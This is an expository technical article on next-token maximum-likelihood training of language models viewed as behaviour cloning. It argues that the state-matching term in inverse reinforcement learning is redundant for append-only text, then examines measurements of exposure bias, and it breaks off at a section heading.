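# Next-Token Maximum Likelihood as Imitation Learning: Sequence Structure, Exposure Bias and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

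## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train most such models to predict the next small piece of a human-written text, then use them to generate whole texts. The usual training method, next-token maximum likelihood, is a form of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. Researchers disagree about how much of the information in those examples this method leaves unused. Some argue that it treats a text as a set of separate predictions, and that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the examples, makes better use of how each word depends on the words before it.

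### Tokens and the factorisation

A token is the unit of text a model works with, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands. Let *x* be the prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*<sub>H</sub> the tokens that follow it. The horizon, H, is the number of tokens after the prompt, and the prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

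No program could store a probability for every possible text. An autoregressive model instead computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prefix, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

$$p(y_{1:H}\mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}p(y_h\mid x,\,y_{<h})$$

Here $y_{<h}$ stands for the tokens before position $h$. Suppose a weather forecaster always answers the prompt "Tomorrow:" with two tokens. The first is "heavy" or "light", with equal probability. After "heavy", the forecaster writes "rain" 80% of the time and "snow" 20% of the time. After "light", "rain" and "snow" are equally likely. The probability of "heavy snow" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

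This factorisation holds for any joint distribution, as Chen notes in *How Generative Models Generate* (2026), so it makes no assumption about language. The only approximation comes from using a particular neural network to estimate the conditional probabilities.

To generate text, the program selects a first token, appends it to the prompt, computes a new distribution from the longer prefix, and repeats until it selects a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. It may sample each token at random from the distribution or always take the most probable one, and the same model produces different texts under the two rules. Under either rule, the program does not change a token after adding it. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental study of a rival design, calls autoregressive models the dominant paradigm and lists the difficulty of revisiting earlier tokens as one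 of their limitations.

### Maximum likelihood and teacher forcing

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that the texts in the training set become as probable as possible. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so for *n* training texts the objective is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p_\theta\!\left(y^i_h\mid x^i,\,y^i_{<h}\right)$$

The negative of each term is the log loss, or cross-entropy, at that token. If a model agrees with the forecaster except that it gives "snow" after "heavy" a probability of 0.02, its loss on the training text "heavy snow", in natural logarithms, is about 0.69 for the first token and 3.91 for the second.

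The prefix in the formula always comes from the training text. Even if the model would have opened with "light", its second prediction still follows "heavy", because the forecaster wrote "heavy". This practice is called teacher forcing. *Professor Forcing* (2016), a paper on the recurrent networks that preceded today's transformers, traces the name to Williams and Zipser (1989) and explains that it refers to feeding the true tokens back into the network during training. "Maximum likelihood" names the objective and "teacher forcing" names the source of the prefixes, but in language modelling the two nearly always go together, and many authors use the terms interchangeably. Teacher forcing is also efficient because the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can compute the loss at every position in parallel, without generating anything.

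When generating text, the model continues from its own earlier tokens instead of the true text. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias.

### The decision problem

A sequential decision problem, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions and a rule for how an action in one state leads to the next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes language generation in these terms, and later papers do so in much the same way.

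| Decision problem | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State, *s* | The prefix |
| Action, *a* | The next token |
| Transition | Appending the token to the prefix |
| Policy, π | The language model's next-token distribution |
| Expert policy, π* | The next-token distribution of whoever wrote the training text |
| Rollout | A text the model generates from its own earlier tokens |
| Reward | A score for the text, which an imitation learner never observes |

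The "expert" here is the policy that generated the data, and it need not be skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let it be an arbitrary policy. For a corpus scraped from the web, the expert policy is the distribution of next tokens that all the corpus's writers, taken together, produce after a given prefix.

A fixed horizon can also accommodate texts of different lengths. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) makes the end-of-sequence token lead to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which carries no reward. In that formulation, the whole reward for a text is given at its last token.

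Text generation differs from most decision problems in that its transitions are deterministic and fully known before training. A robot that turns its wheel by ten degrees may end up in slightly different places depending on the road, whereas appending "snow" to "heavy" always gives "heavy snow".

Text is also unusual in that every state contains its own history. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) call such a process accretive in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, meaning that every earlier state and action can be read off from the current state. A car that has drifted towards the kerb can steer back to the middle of the lane, and its position then holds no trace of the detour. A model that has written a wrong word can add a correction, but the prefix from then on contains both the error and the correction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there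 are also about 10⁴⁷ possible prefixes of ten tokens, so almost every long prefix that a model meets is new to it, whether a person or the model wrote it. The model's predictions therefore depend on how well it generalises from similar prefixes.

State transitions in text generation are not always deterministic. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that when a model acts as an agent, the observations its tools return also become part of the state. The learner does not know in advance, for example, what a search engine will return.

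The state-visitation distribution of a policy, $d^{\pi}_h$, gives the probability that the policy reaches each prefix at step *h* when it generates by itself. Only one path leads to any prefix, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At the second step, the forecaster's visitation distribution is one half on "heavy" and one half on "light".

### Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning

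The oldest and simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning. The learner collects the states that the expert visited, together with the action the expert took in each, and trains a predictor from one to the other as in any supervised learning problem. For a per-step loss ℓ, it minimises

$$L^{BC}(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}_h}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The expectation runs over the expert's visitation distribution. Textbook versions assume an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and let ℓ count the learner's disagreements. That suits text badly, since most prefixes have many reasonable continuations. Suppose instead that the loss is the average surprise at the expert's action:

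$$\ell(s,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

For text, a state drawn from the expert's visitation distribution is a prefix of a human-written document, and the expert's action is the next token in that document. Replacing the two expectations with averages over a corpus gives the next-token objective of the previous section, with its sign reversed and up to a scaling factor. Arora and colleagues derive this equivalence, and Rohatgi and colleagues also treat next-token prediction as log-loss behaviour cloning applied to text. Because the two loss functions are equivalent, theorems about log-loss behaviour cloning apply to language models wherever their other assumptions hold.

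Arora and colleagues replace −log π with log(π*/π) for their analysis. This subtracts the expert's own unpredictability, so a perfect imitator has zero loss. The subtracted amount does not depend on the model, so the best model stays the same.

The formula also makes it easy to see where cloning and imitation part ways. What the user of a policy cares about is its behaviour in the states that it reaches itself:

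$$L^{I}(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_h}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

Only the distribution under the expectation has changed, from the expert's prefixes to the learner's.

Developers use this objective in pretraining, on a very large and general corpus, and in supervised fine-tuning, on a smaller set of prompts with chosen responses. Both stages rely predominantly on next-token maximum likelihood, according to Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage, optimises a reward learned from people's preferences, so it is not behavioural cloning, though it starts from a cloned model and usually penalises departures from it. Some teams use the robotics term themselves. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes its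 fine-tuning stage as behavioural cloning and sums the log loss over the tokens of each response, given the prompt. The expert is another language model, which wrote the responses.

### What the learner has to go on

Imitation methods differ at least as much in the information they need as in the loss they minimise. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) groups them by the information they need, and this grouping fits text well.

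Behaviour cloning requires only *fixed demonstrations*. In the weather example, the learner has only the forecaster's archive. It can check its predictions at every prefix in the archive, but it has no evidence about what the forecaster would have done after any other prefix.

If the learner also has *its own rollouts*, it can generate forecasts and compare them with the archive. If "heavy snow" makes up a tenth of the archive but a hundredth of the rollouts, something is wrong, even though nobody has marked any forecast as bad. As Swamy and colleagues stress, such comparisons can detect differences in which states the two policies visit, whereas cloning compares only their choices in the expert's states. Much of inverse reinforcement learning uses this information.

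*An expert who answers queries* provides even more information. The learner generates a prefix, perhaps one the expert would never have produced, and the expert says what should come next. Foster and colleagues call this the online setting, in contrast to the offline setting, where the demonstrations are fixed. Human authors are rarely available for this, but a larger language model can stand in for them by scoring or continuing text that a smaller model has begun. Song and Zheng survey this arrangement and caution that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

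Rollouts on a robot cause wear and carry risk, unless a good simulator is available. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) distinguish a learner that has only demonstrations from one that also knows exactly how actions lead to states. A language model without tools always has this knowledge, because each action appends a token to the text. Anyone with the demonstrations can therefore also generate rollouts using only computation, but this does not give them access to an expert.

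The terms *offline* and *off-policy* are easily confused. Offline learning uses a fixed collection of data. Data is *on-policy* if the current version of the model generated it, and off-policy otherwise. Rollouts saved from last week's model were on-policy when it generated them, but they become off-policy as training changes the model.

### Three distances between distributions over texts

A model imitates an expert well when its distribution over whole sequences, Q, is close to the expert's distribution, P. Three measures of the gap between them recur in the theory.

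The joint KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the expert's texts, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Given unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimises the joint KL, because the expected log loss equals the joint KL plus a constant that depends only on the expert. By the chain rule, the joint KL is exactly the sum, over positions, of the KL between the expert's and the model's next-token distributions, averaged over the expert's prefixes. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) use this rule heavily in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*.

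The total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference in probability:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{y}\left|P(y)-Q(y)\right|$$

Complete texts can be scored between 0 and 1, for example on correctness or coherence. The total variation distance between the model's and the expert's distributions over texts is the largest amount by which the model's average score can fall below the expert's, across all such scoring rules.

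The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{y}\left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

In this form, $D_H^2$ ranges from 0 to 2, though some authors halve it. The Hellinger distance $D_H$ is never smaller than the total variation distance, so it also limits the loss on any bounded score. Theorists often prefer it because it gives sharper statistical results.

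The earlier model agrees with the forecaster except after "heavy", where it gives "snow" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2. It produces "heavy snow" with probability 0.01, compared with the forecaster's 0.1, and "heavy rain" with probability 0.49, compared with the forecaster's 0.4. A more extreme model gives "snow" a probability of two in a million after "heavy".

| Distance from the forecaster | "snow" after "heavy": 0.02 | "snow" after "heavy": 0.000002 |
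|---|---|---|
| Joint KL | 0.149 | 1.062 |
| Total variation | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.051 | 0.105 |

The two models are about equally good for most readers of the forecasts, since both almost never predict heavy snow. Total variation hardly changes from one model to the other and the squared Hellinger distance doubles, but the joint KL grows sevenfold. This reflects a general property that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. KL, unlike the bounded distances, can put a disproportionately large weight on sequences that the model gives a small probability. If the model ruled out "heavy snow", the joint KL would be infinite, while the total variation distance would still be 0.1 and the squared Hellinger distance would be about 0.106.

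## What the next-token loss counts and what it is said to leave out

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the fullest argument that next-token maximum likelihood wastes information. They hold that some imitation learning methods "more effectively utilize the sequential structure underlying autoregressive generation". They support this with experiments and with a theoretical argument that has three premises.

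### The premises

The first premise is that the loss scores each prediction against the next token in the data, given the true prefix, as the formula shows.

The second is that the loss has no term for what a token does to later prefixes. A model that opens with "light" has to continue from "light", and it may be better or worse at that than at continuing from "heavy", but the loss for the first token doesn't reflect this. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, optimises each action for its impact on the whole future trajectory. They expect this to reduce exposure bias and compounding error, in which early mistakes cause later ones.

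The third premise is that another objective does take account of the states a policy visits. Under it, the learner compares how often it and the expert reach each state and take each action there. With *s*₀ for the prompt and *s*<sub>t</sub> for the prefix after *t* tokens, the definitions are

$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad \mu^{\pi}(s,a)=\rho^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

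The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives early steps more weight than late ones, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. The learner minimises a divergence between its own state-action distribution μ<sup>π</sup> and the expert's, μ\*, usually with a bonus for randomness. If the divergence is a KL, it splits in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{*}\|\mu^{\pi})=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^{*}\|\rho^{\pi})}_{\text{state term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{*}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]}_{\text{action term}}$$

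Minimising the action term is maximum likelihood training with discounted token weights. Wulfmeier and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning trains a model to match the expert's actions, as maximum likelihood does, and also the states the expert visits.

Researchers still object that cross-entropy training optimises next-token prediction under teacher forcing, not the behaviour of whole sequences in the model's own rollouts (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026, *Matching Features, Not Tokens*).

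### Whose prefixes the average runs over

Wulfmeier and colleagues call the divergence in this decomposition the reverse KL, but it is averaged over the expert's states and actions, and current work on language models usually calls that direction forward. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), for example, describes supervised fine-tuning as minimising the forward KL and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as minimising the reverse KL.

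The label may come from the control literature. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses a family of divergences, each defined by a function *f*. In its notation, *f*(*t*) = −log *t* gives KL(policy ‖ expert), which is indeed the reverse KL. Wulfmeier and colleagues choose the same function but enter the two distributions in the opposite order, which gives the forward KL.

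The direction of the KL divergence matters a good deal for the second premise. Suppose a model of the weather forecaster is stuck at 2% for "snow" after "heavy", but the probability that it opens with "heavy" can vary. Under the forward KL, its bad predictions after "heavy" are weighted by the forecaster's frequency of one half, however often the model itself writes the word, so its best opening is the forecaster's, 50% "heavy". Under the reverse KL, they are weighted by the model's own frequency, and the best opening is about 46% "heavy", because using the badly predicted prefix less often slightly lowers the divergence.

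This is the kind of dependence on later prefixes that the second premise describes, and it comes from averaging over the model's own text. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) analyses such an objective for on-policy distillation, in which a student model is trained on its own output as scored by a teacher model. The sequence-level loss weights everything that follows a prefix by the student's probability of writing that prefix, so changing the parameters changes both the predictions and their weights. If the model in the example could also correct its prediction after "heavy", avoiding the word would no longer lower the loss, and both directions of the KL would have their minimum at the forecaster's own probabilities.

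### The token losses add up to a sequence loss

The main objection to the argument starts from an identity that Wulfmeier and colleagues themselves write down. They introduce maximum likelihood as maximising the log-probability of whole training sequences, then expand it into a sum over tokens. The sum over tokens is therefore a way of computing the log-probability of the whole sequence.

The same holds for the joint KL, and the chain rule for it takes only a few lines to prove. The log of the ratio between the expert's distribution, P, and the model's, Q, is a sum over tokens:

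$$\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}$$

Now average both sides over the expert's texts. The left side becomes the joint KL. On the right, the term for position *h* does not involve any token after *h*, so those tokens drop out of its average. With the prefix held fixed, averaging over the token at position *h* gives the KL between the two next-token distributions. Averaging that over prefixes gives the chain rule:

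$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^{*}}_{h}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

This is an equality, and it already includes interactions between positions because each conditional distribution takes the whole prefix as input. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that distributions over complete texts and next-token rules correspond one-to-one.

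Xu and colleagues conclude that a small joint KL limits how badly the model's own rollouts can do, even though training never produced any. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the joint KL, and so is the loss on any score between 0 and 1. A joint KL of 0.02 therefore guarantees an average score within 0.1 of the expert's. The guarantee weakens quickly as sequences get longer. A model with an average KL of 0.01 per token reaches a joint KL of 2 after 200 tokens, at which point the bound is 1 and rules out nothing.

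So the first two premises are true, but they do not imply that the loss leaves out sequence structure. The argument must depend on the third premise, particularly the state term.

### In text, the state term repeats the action term

For text and this divergence, the state term adds nothing to maximum likelihood. This follows in a few steps from the definitions Wulfmeier and colleagues give, although they present the term as an addition.

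Let *K*<sub>j</sub> be the KL between the expert's and the model's next-token distributions after *j* tokens, averaged over the expert's prefixes, so *K*₀ is for the first token. By the chain rule, the KL between the two distributions over the first *j* tokens is *K*₀ + … + *K*<sub>j−1</sub>.

The action term is simply these quantities with the discounted weights:

$$\text{action term}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^{j}K_j$$

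For the state term, note that a prefix of *j* tokens can occur only at step *j*, because every step adds exactly one token. Its weight in ρ is therefore (1 − γ)γ<sup>j</sup> times the probability of writing it, a formula that Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, give for text without editing. In the ratio of the expert's weight to the model's, the discount cancels and only the ratio of the prefix probabilities remains. Hence

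$$\text{state term}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^{j}\,(K_0+K_1+\dots+K_{j-1})$$

Each *K*<sub>j</sub> appears in this sum at step *j* + 1 and at every step after that. Its total weight is

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^{j+1}+\gamma^{j+2}+\dots\right)=\gamma^{j+1}$$

Adding its weight in the action term gives (1 − γ)γ<sup>j</sup> + γ<sup>j+1</sup> = γ<sup>j</sup>, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{*}\|\mu^{\pi})=\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^{j}K_j=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\times\text{action term}$$

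The full objective is the action term multiplied by a constant, so both rank all models in the same order and have gradients that point the same way. This is because a prefix records every choice that led to it. Any mismatch in how often the two policies visit a prefix must come from mismatches in earlier tokens, which the action term already includes.

Two models of the forecaster, with γ = 0.9, provide a check. Model A matches the forecaster except that it gives "snow" a probability of 0.02 after "heavy". Model B has the same fault and also opens with "heavy" only 40% of the time.

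| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| *K*₀ (first token) | 0 | 0.0204 |
| *K*₁ (second token) | 0.1491 | 0.1491 |
| Action term, 0.1 × (*K*₀ + 0.9 *K*₁) | 0.0134 | 0.0155 |
| State term | 0.1208 | 0.1391 |
| Sum | 0.1342 | 0.1546 |

For model B, the state term has three parts. At step 0 both policies are at the prompt, so the divergence is zero. Step 1 has a weight of 0.09 and a divergence of *K*₀. All later steps together have a weight of 0.81, and their divergence is the joint KL of the finished texts, 0.1695. The total is 0.0018 + 0.1373 = 0.1391. The state term is far from negligible, at nine times the action term, but this ratio is the same for both models and would be for any other.

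### What the redundancy depends on

The infinite sum matters, and the absorbing state after the end-of-sequence token has to contain the finished text so that the text keeps counting at every later step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) derives the closest published result, for a finite text without discounting. Matching distributions over whole texts by forward KL gives exactly the fine-tuning loss, while matching state-action distributions gives the same loss with weights that decline from the first token to the last. The weights decline because the first token is part of every later prefix and so counts many times, while the last token counts once. Sun interprets these weights as a way of avoiding compounding error. The weighting does differ from ordinary training, but the difference is modest because the token losses could be weighted the same way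 without inverse reinforcement learning.

The discount also changes how much each token counts. At γ = 0.99, the seventieth token counts half as much as the first, whereas ordinary training weights them equally. The discount would have this effect even without the state term.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random in the prefixes it reaches itself. This bonus is not redundant. But because the state term only multiplies the action term, its only effect on the combined objective is to reduce the bonus's relative weight, by a factor of ten at γ = 0.9, which a smaller coefficient on the bonus would also do.

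The most important condition is that different histories never lead to the same state, but in control they often do. Two policies can differ in their actions and still visit nearly the same positions, as with the car that steers back from the kerb. The state term then distinguishes mistakes the policy corrects from those it does not, which the action term cannot do. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulated control tasks. Adversarial methods of inverse reinforcement learning differ from behaviour cloning both in matching visited states and in the divergence they use, so the researchers built a method that matches states but keeps cloning's forward KL. They concluded that matching the expert's state distribution contributed most to the adversarial methods' advantage over cloning.

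The third premise is therefore well supported in the field it comes from, but the mechanism behind it is missing in ordinary text generation. Wulfmeier and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that a model that only appends tokens cannot recover exactly from a mistake. Cundy and Ermon change the problem by giving the model a backspace action. The same text can then occur at several steps, so the simple formula for its weight fails and matching states can again provide separate information.

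The algorithms that Wulfmeier and colleagues tested still differ from maximum likelihood. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and another uses a χ² divergence, which leads to a likelihood loss with an added temporal-difference penalty. Neither divergence splits into token losses as the KL does. If these algorithms do better than maximum likelihood, the cause must be something other than the state term in the KL decomposition.

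### Five ways in which likelihood might still ignore structure

The claim that likelihood ignores sequential structure can mean several things that the chain rule leaves open. Each calls for different evidence.

*No training signal outside the data.* Suppose two models both open with "severe", a word the forecaster never uses, 1% of the time. One then writes "rain" and the other writes gibberish, but they are otherwise identical. Their joint KL from the forecaster is the same, even with unlimited data, because the average runs only over the forecaster's texts. Cundy and Ermon make the general complaint that the KL leaves the model's behaviour away from the data essentially undetermined. But the two models differ in only 1% of their rollouts, so how much the gap matters depends on how often models produce such prefixes. Measurements of exposure bias test this by comparing what a model writes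 after human prefixes with what it writes after its own. Training on the model's own outputs tests whether supplying the missing signal helps.

Maximum likelihood commits the learner to one divergence, the forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the expert does. A model that cannot match the expert exactly therefore tends to spread its probability too widely. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that several imitation methods amount to minimising different divergences. They argue for the reverse KL when experts do the same task in several distinct ways, because cloning often produces behaviour somewhere between them.

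The forward KL is also unusual in that it splits into a separate loss for each token. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows this in models that fill in masked tokens. The paper's alternative loss, (1 − *p*<sup>α</sup>)/α for a sequence of probability *p*, keeps the tokens coupled, whereas the logarithm separates them. Applied to model B with α = ½, it makes the gradient from "heavy rain" count seven times as much as the gradient from "heavy snow", because model B gives "heavy snow" so little probability. With this coupling, even a model with unlimited capacity would write "heavy rain" 54% of the time instead of the forecaster's 40%. Comparisons between divergences test whether the forward KL is a poor choice, as does theoretical work that evaluates likelihood-trained models by the squared Hellinger distance.

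The chain rule concerns averages over the expert's whole distribution, but a learner has only a sample. Two objectives with the same minimum under unlimited data can generalise differently when trained on a thousand texts. Relevant results include experiments that vary the size of the training set, and theorems about how many demonstrations a learner needs if some model in the class is exactly right. Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned a model so that features of its rollouts matched those of the reference texts, and it reached a lower cross-entropy on held-out text than supervised fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy directly, so its worse result suggests a problem with generalisation or optimisation, not with the choice of objective.

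If limited capacity means that no model in the class matches the expert, the training objective affects where the learned model is wrong. The model that was stuck at 2% for "snow" is a small example. Jiang and colleagues show in theory that maximum likelihood can select a poor model even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and no shift between training and generated prefixes. Results on misspecification therefore test capacity together with the choice of divergence, and are not evidence about exposure bias.

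Optimisation can fail even when a good model exists and minimises the loss, because gradient descent may never find it. The dispute over planning concerns this kind of failure. Blondel and colleagues prove that, if the functions involved are unrestricted, supervised training of autoregressive models is equivalent to supervised training of energy-based models, which score whole sequences at once. In that setting, the next-token objective does not prevent a model from looking ahead. Tasks in which the right first token depends on a distant goal test whether real networks learn to look ahead under teacher forcing.

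Comparisons of inverse reinforcement learning with maximum likelihood on standard benchmarks are harder to interpret because the methods usually differ in several of these ways at once. A single method may change the divergence, add an entropy bonus and train on rollouts. Better scores would show that the combination works on that task, but finding the cause requires experiments that change one ingredient at a time.

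## Exposure bias: what it means and how it has been measured

Likelihood training might neglect sequence structure in several ways, and researchers have tried hardest to measure exposure bias. A model trained only on human-written prefixes may predict badly after prefixes it generated itself. Experiments are needed to determine how badly, because the guarantee from a small joint KL is too loose to settle the question for texts of more than a few hundred tokens.

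### Origin of the term

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described exposure bias, though not by that name, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. While training networks to caption images, parse sentences and recognise speech, they observed that an early mistake becomes part of the input to later predictions and can take the model into a region of the state space that it never saw in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the true tokens in training prefixes with the model's own predictions. This improved the parser, but with only 40,000 training sentences, they could not tell whether the method had reduced the mismatch between training and inference or only reduced overfitting. An improvement from a remedy is therefore weak evidence of how large the exposure bias was.

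The term "exposure bias" comes from Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They applied it to models trained only on true text, never on their own output, and expected the resulting errors to accumulate quickly. They also distinguished exposure bias from two other problems. One is that the training loss scores single words, while people judge a translation or summary as a whole. The other is search error, which occurs because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text.

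Suppose a model of the weather forecaster opens with "light" 51% of the time and is otherwise perfect. A program that always picks the most probable next token starts with "light" and produces a text with probability 0.255, although "heavy rain" has probability 0.392. The model's probabilities are almost exactly right, so the error comes from the search. Beam search reduces such errors by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable ones.

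The original definition claims both that a model predicts worse after its own prefixes than after true ones and that the damage grows as the text gets longer, but the first claim can be true without the second.

### Error after true prefixes and after the model's own

Arora and colleagues turned the idea into a number. They take the cloning loss, $L^{BC}$, and the imitation loss, $L^{I}$, with the KL between the expert's and the model's next-token distributions as the loss in each state, and add each one up over the first *l* tokens only. The cloning sum, *E*<sub>l</sub>, averages over the expert's prefixes and equals the joint KL for those tokens. The imitation sum, *R*<sub>l</sub>, is the regret. It averages over the prefixes that the model writes under a given decoding rule, such as random sampling. The excess accumulated error is the difference as a percentage of the error after true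 prefixes:

$$\text{ExAccErr}_l=100\%\times\frac{R_l-E_l}{E_l}$$

A value of zero means the model predicts equally well, on average, after both kinds of prefix. If errors compound, the percentage should rise with *l*.

Comparing three models of the forecaster shows what affects the measure. All three generate by random sampling. They give "snow" a probability of 0.02 after "heavy", instead of 0.2, and predict correctly after "light". They differ only in how often they start with "heavy".

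| Opens with "heavy" | Error after true prefixes | Error after own prefixes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1695 | 0.1397 | −18% |
| 50% | 0.1491 | 0.1491 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.1695 | 0.1993 | +18% |

The second model predicts poorly but has no exposure bias. The excess is positive when a model too often generates the prefixes after which it predicts badly, and negative when it generates them too rarely. The first model accumulates less error than *E*<sub>l</sub>, which Arora and colleagues treat as the minimum.

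### The GPT-2 experiment

Arora and colleagues tested the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a small model even in 2022, when they published. Nobody knows how probable a human writer would find each possible next token, so they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for the expert. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from the same collection and let the model continue each one, up to 512 tokens.

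They compared six decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and their beam search kept five partial texts. Plain sampling draws each token from the model's unmodified distribution, while sampling at a temperature of 1.2 flattens the distribution first. Top-k sampling draws from the 100 most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.94.

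| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 | 7,833 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 | 10,966 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 | 23,729 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 | 25,225 |
| Top-k | 35% | 0.17 | 26,251 |
| Top-p | 49% | 0.22 | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 | 28,739 |

The excess rose almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues call this growth near-quadratic, which describes the curve's shape fairly well but suggests far too large an error. If the 61% excess applies at 512 tokens, the regret there is about 824 times the average error per token, compared with 512 times without exposure bias and about 262,000 times in the quadratic worst case.

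They also asked whether perplexity reveals the problem. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token on held-out human text, and developers often use it to compare models. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token after true prefixes, but only at 0.40 with the regret divided by length. The first correlation had to be close to 1, because the two quantities differ only by a term that does not depend on the model. The second is more informative, but it comes from a single model at different text lengths, so it does not show whether a model with a better perplexity accumulates less excess error.

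### The stand-in expert and the decoding rule

The fine-tuned GPT-2 is a questionable reference for strange text because it too was trained on human-written prefixes. Its predictions after a garbled passage are as much an extrapolation as those of the model under test. The KL divergence between them then measures how far apart two networks are, which may be more or less than the tested model's distance from a human writer. Also, only the reference model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia. If the tested model drifts from encyclopaedic prose towards the general web text it was trained on, the divergence may grow even if no error has caused another.

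The decoding rule is a bigger problem for the inference. Maximum likelihood training fits a distribution, and only plain sampling draws from it. Even with a nearly perfect model, greedy decoding produces text that differs from human text, because human writers do not always choose the most probable word.

The effect can be very large. A fourth model of the forecaster has the same fault after "heavy" but opens with "heavy" 51% of the time. Under plain sampling, its excess error is 2%. Under greedy decoding, the same model with the same parameters opens every forecast with "heavy", so its bad predictions after that word affect every forecast, and its excess error is about 100%.

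Arora and colleagues point out that the decoding rule does not change the error after human prefixes. They conclude that the model and its training cannot explain the differences in text quality, and they attribute the better text under sampling to lower exposure bias. But every row of the table uses the same parameters, so the whole range from 25% to 70% is due to decoding. The best estimate of training's contribution is the 39% for plain sampling, though the doubts about the stand-in expert apply to that figure too.

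Their quality scores are also weak evidence that excess error makes text worse. The scores measure repetition and vocabulary variety, and a program that picked words at random would do very well on both.

The first author's later doctoral thesis, *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (Arora, 2024), adds a second explanation based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. A model's entropy stays within a narrow band on human text and when the model samples, but greedy decoding and beam search take it outside that band. The thesis proposes a decoder that is greedy most of the time and samples only when entropy rises above the band, and reports that it wrote more fluent text than other decoders. Much of the repetition can therefore be fixed without retraining. The thesis describes both the entropy explanation and the earlier error-accumulation explanation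 as partial.

### Models that recover from damaged prefixes

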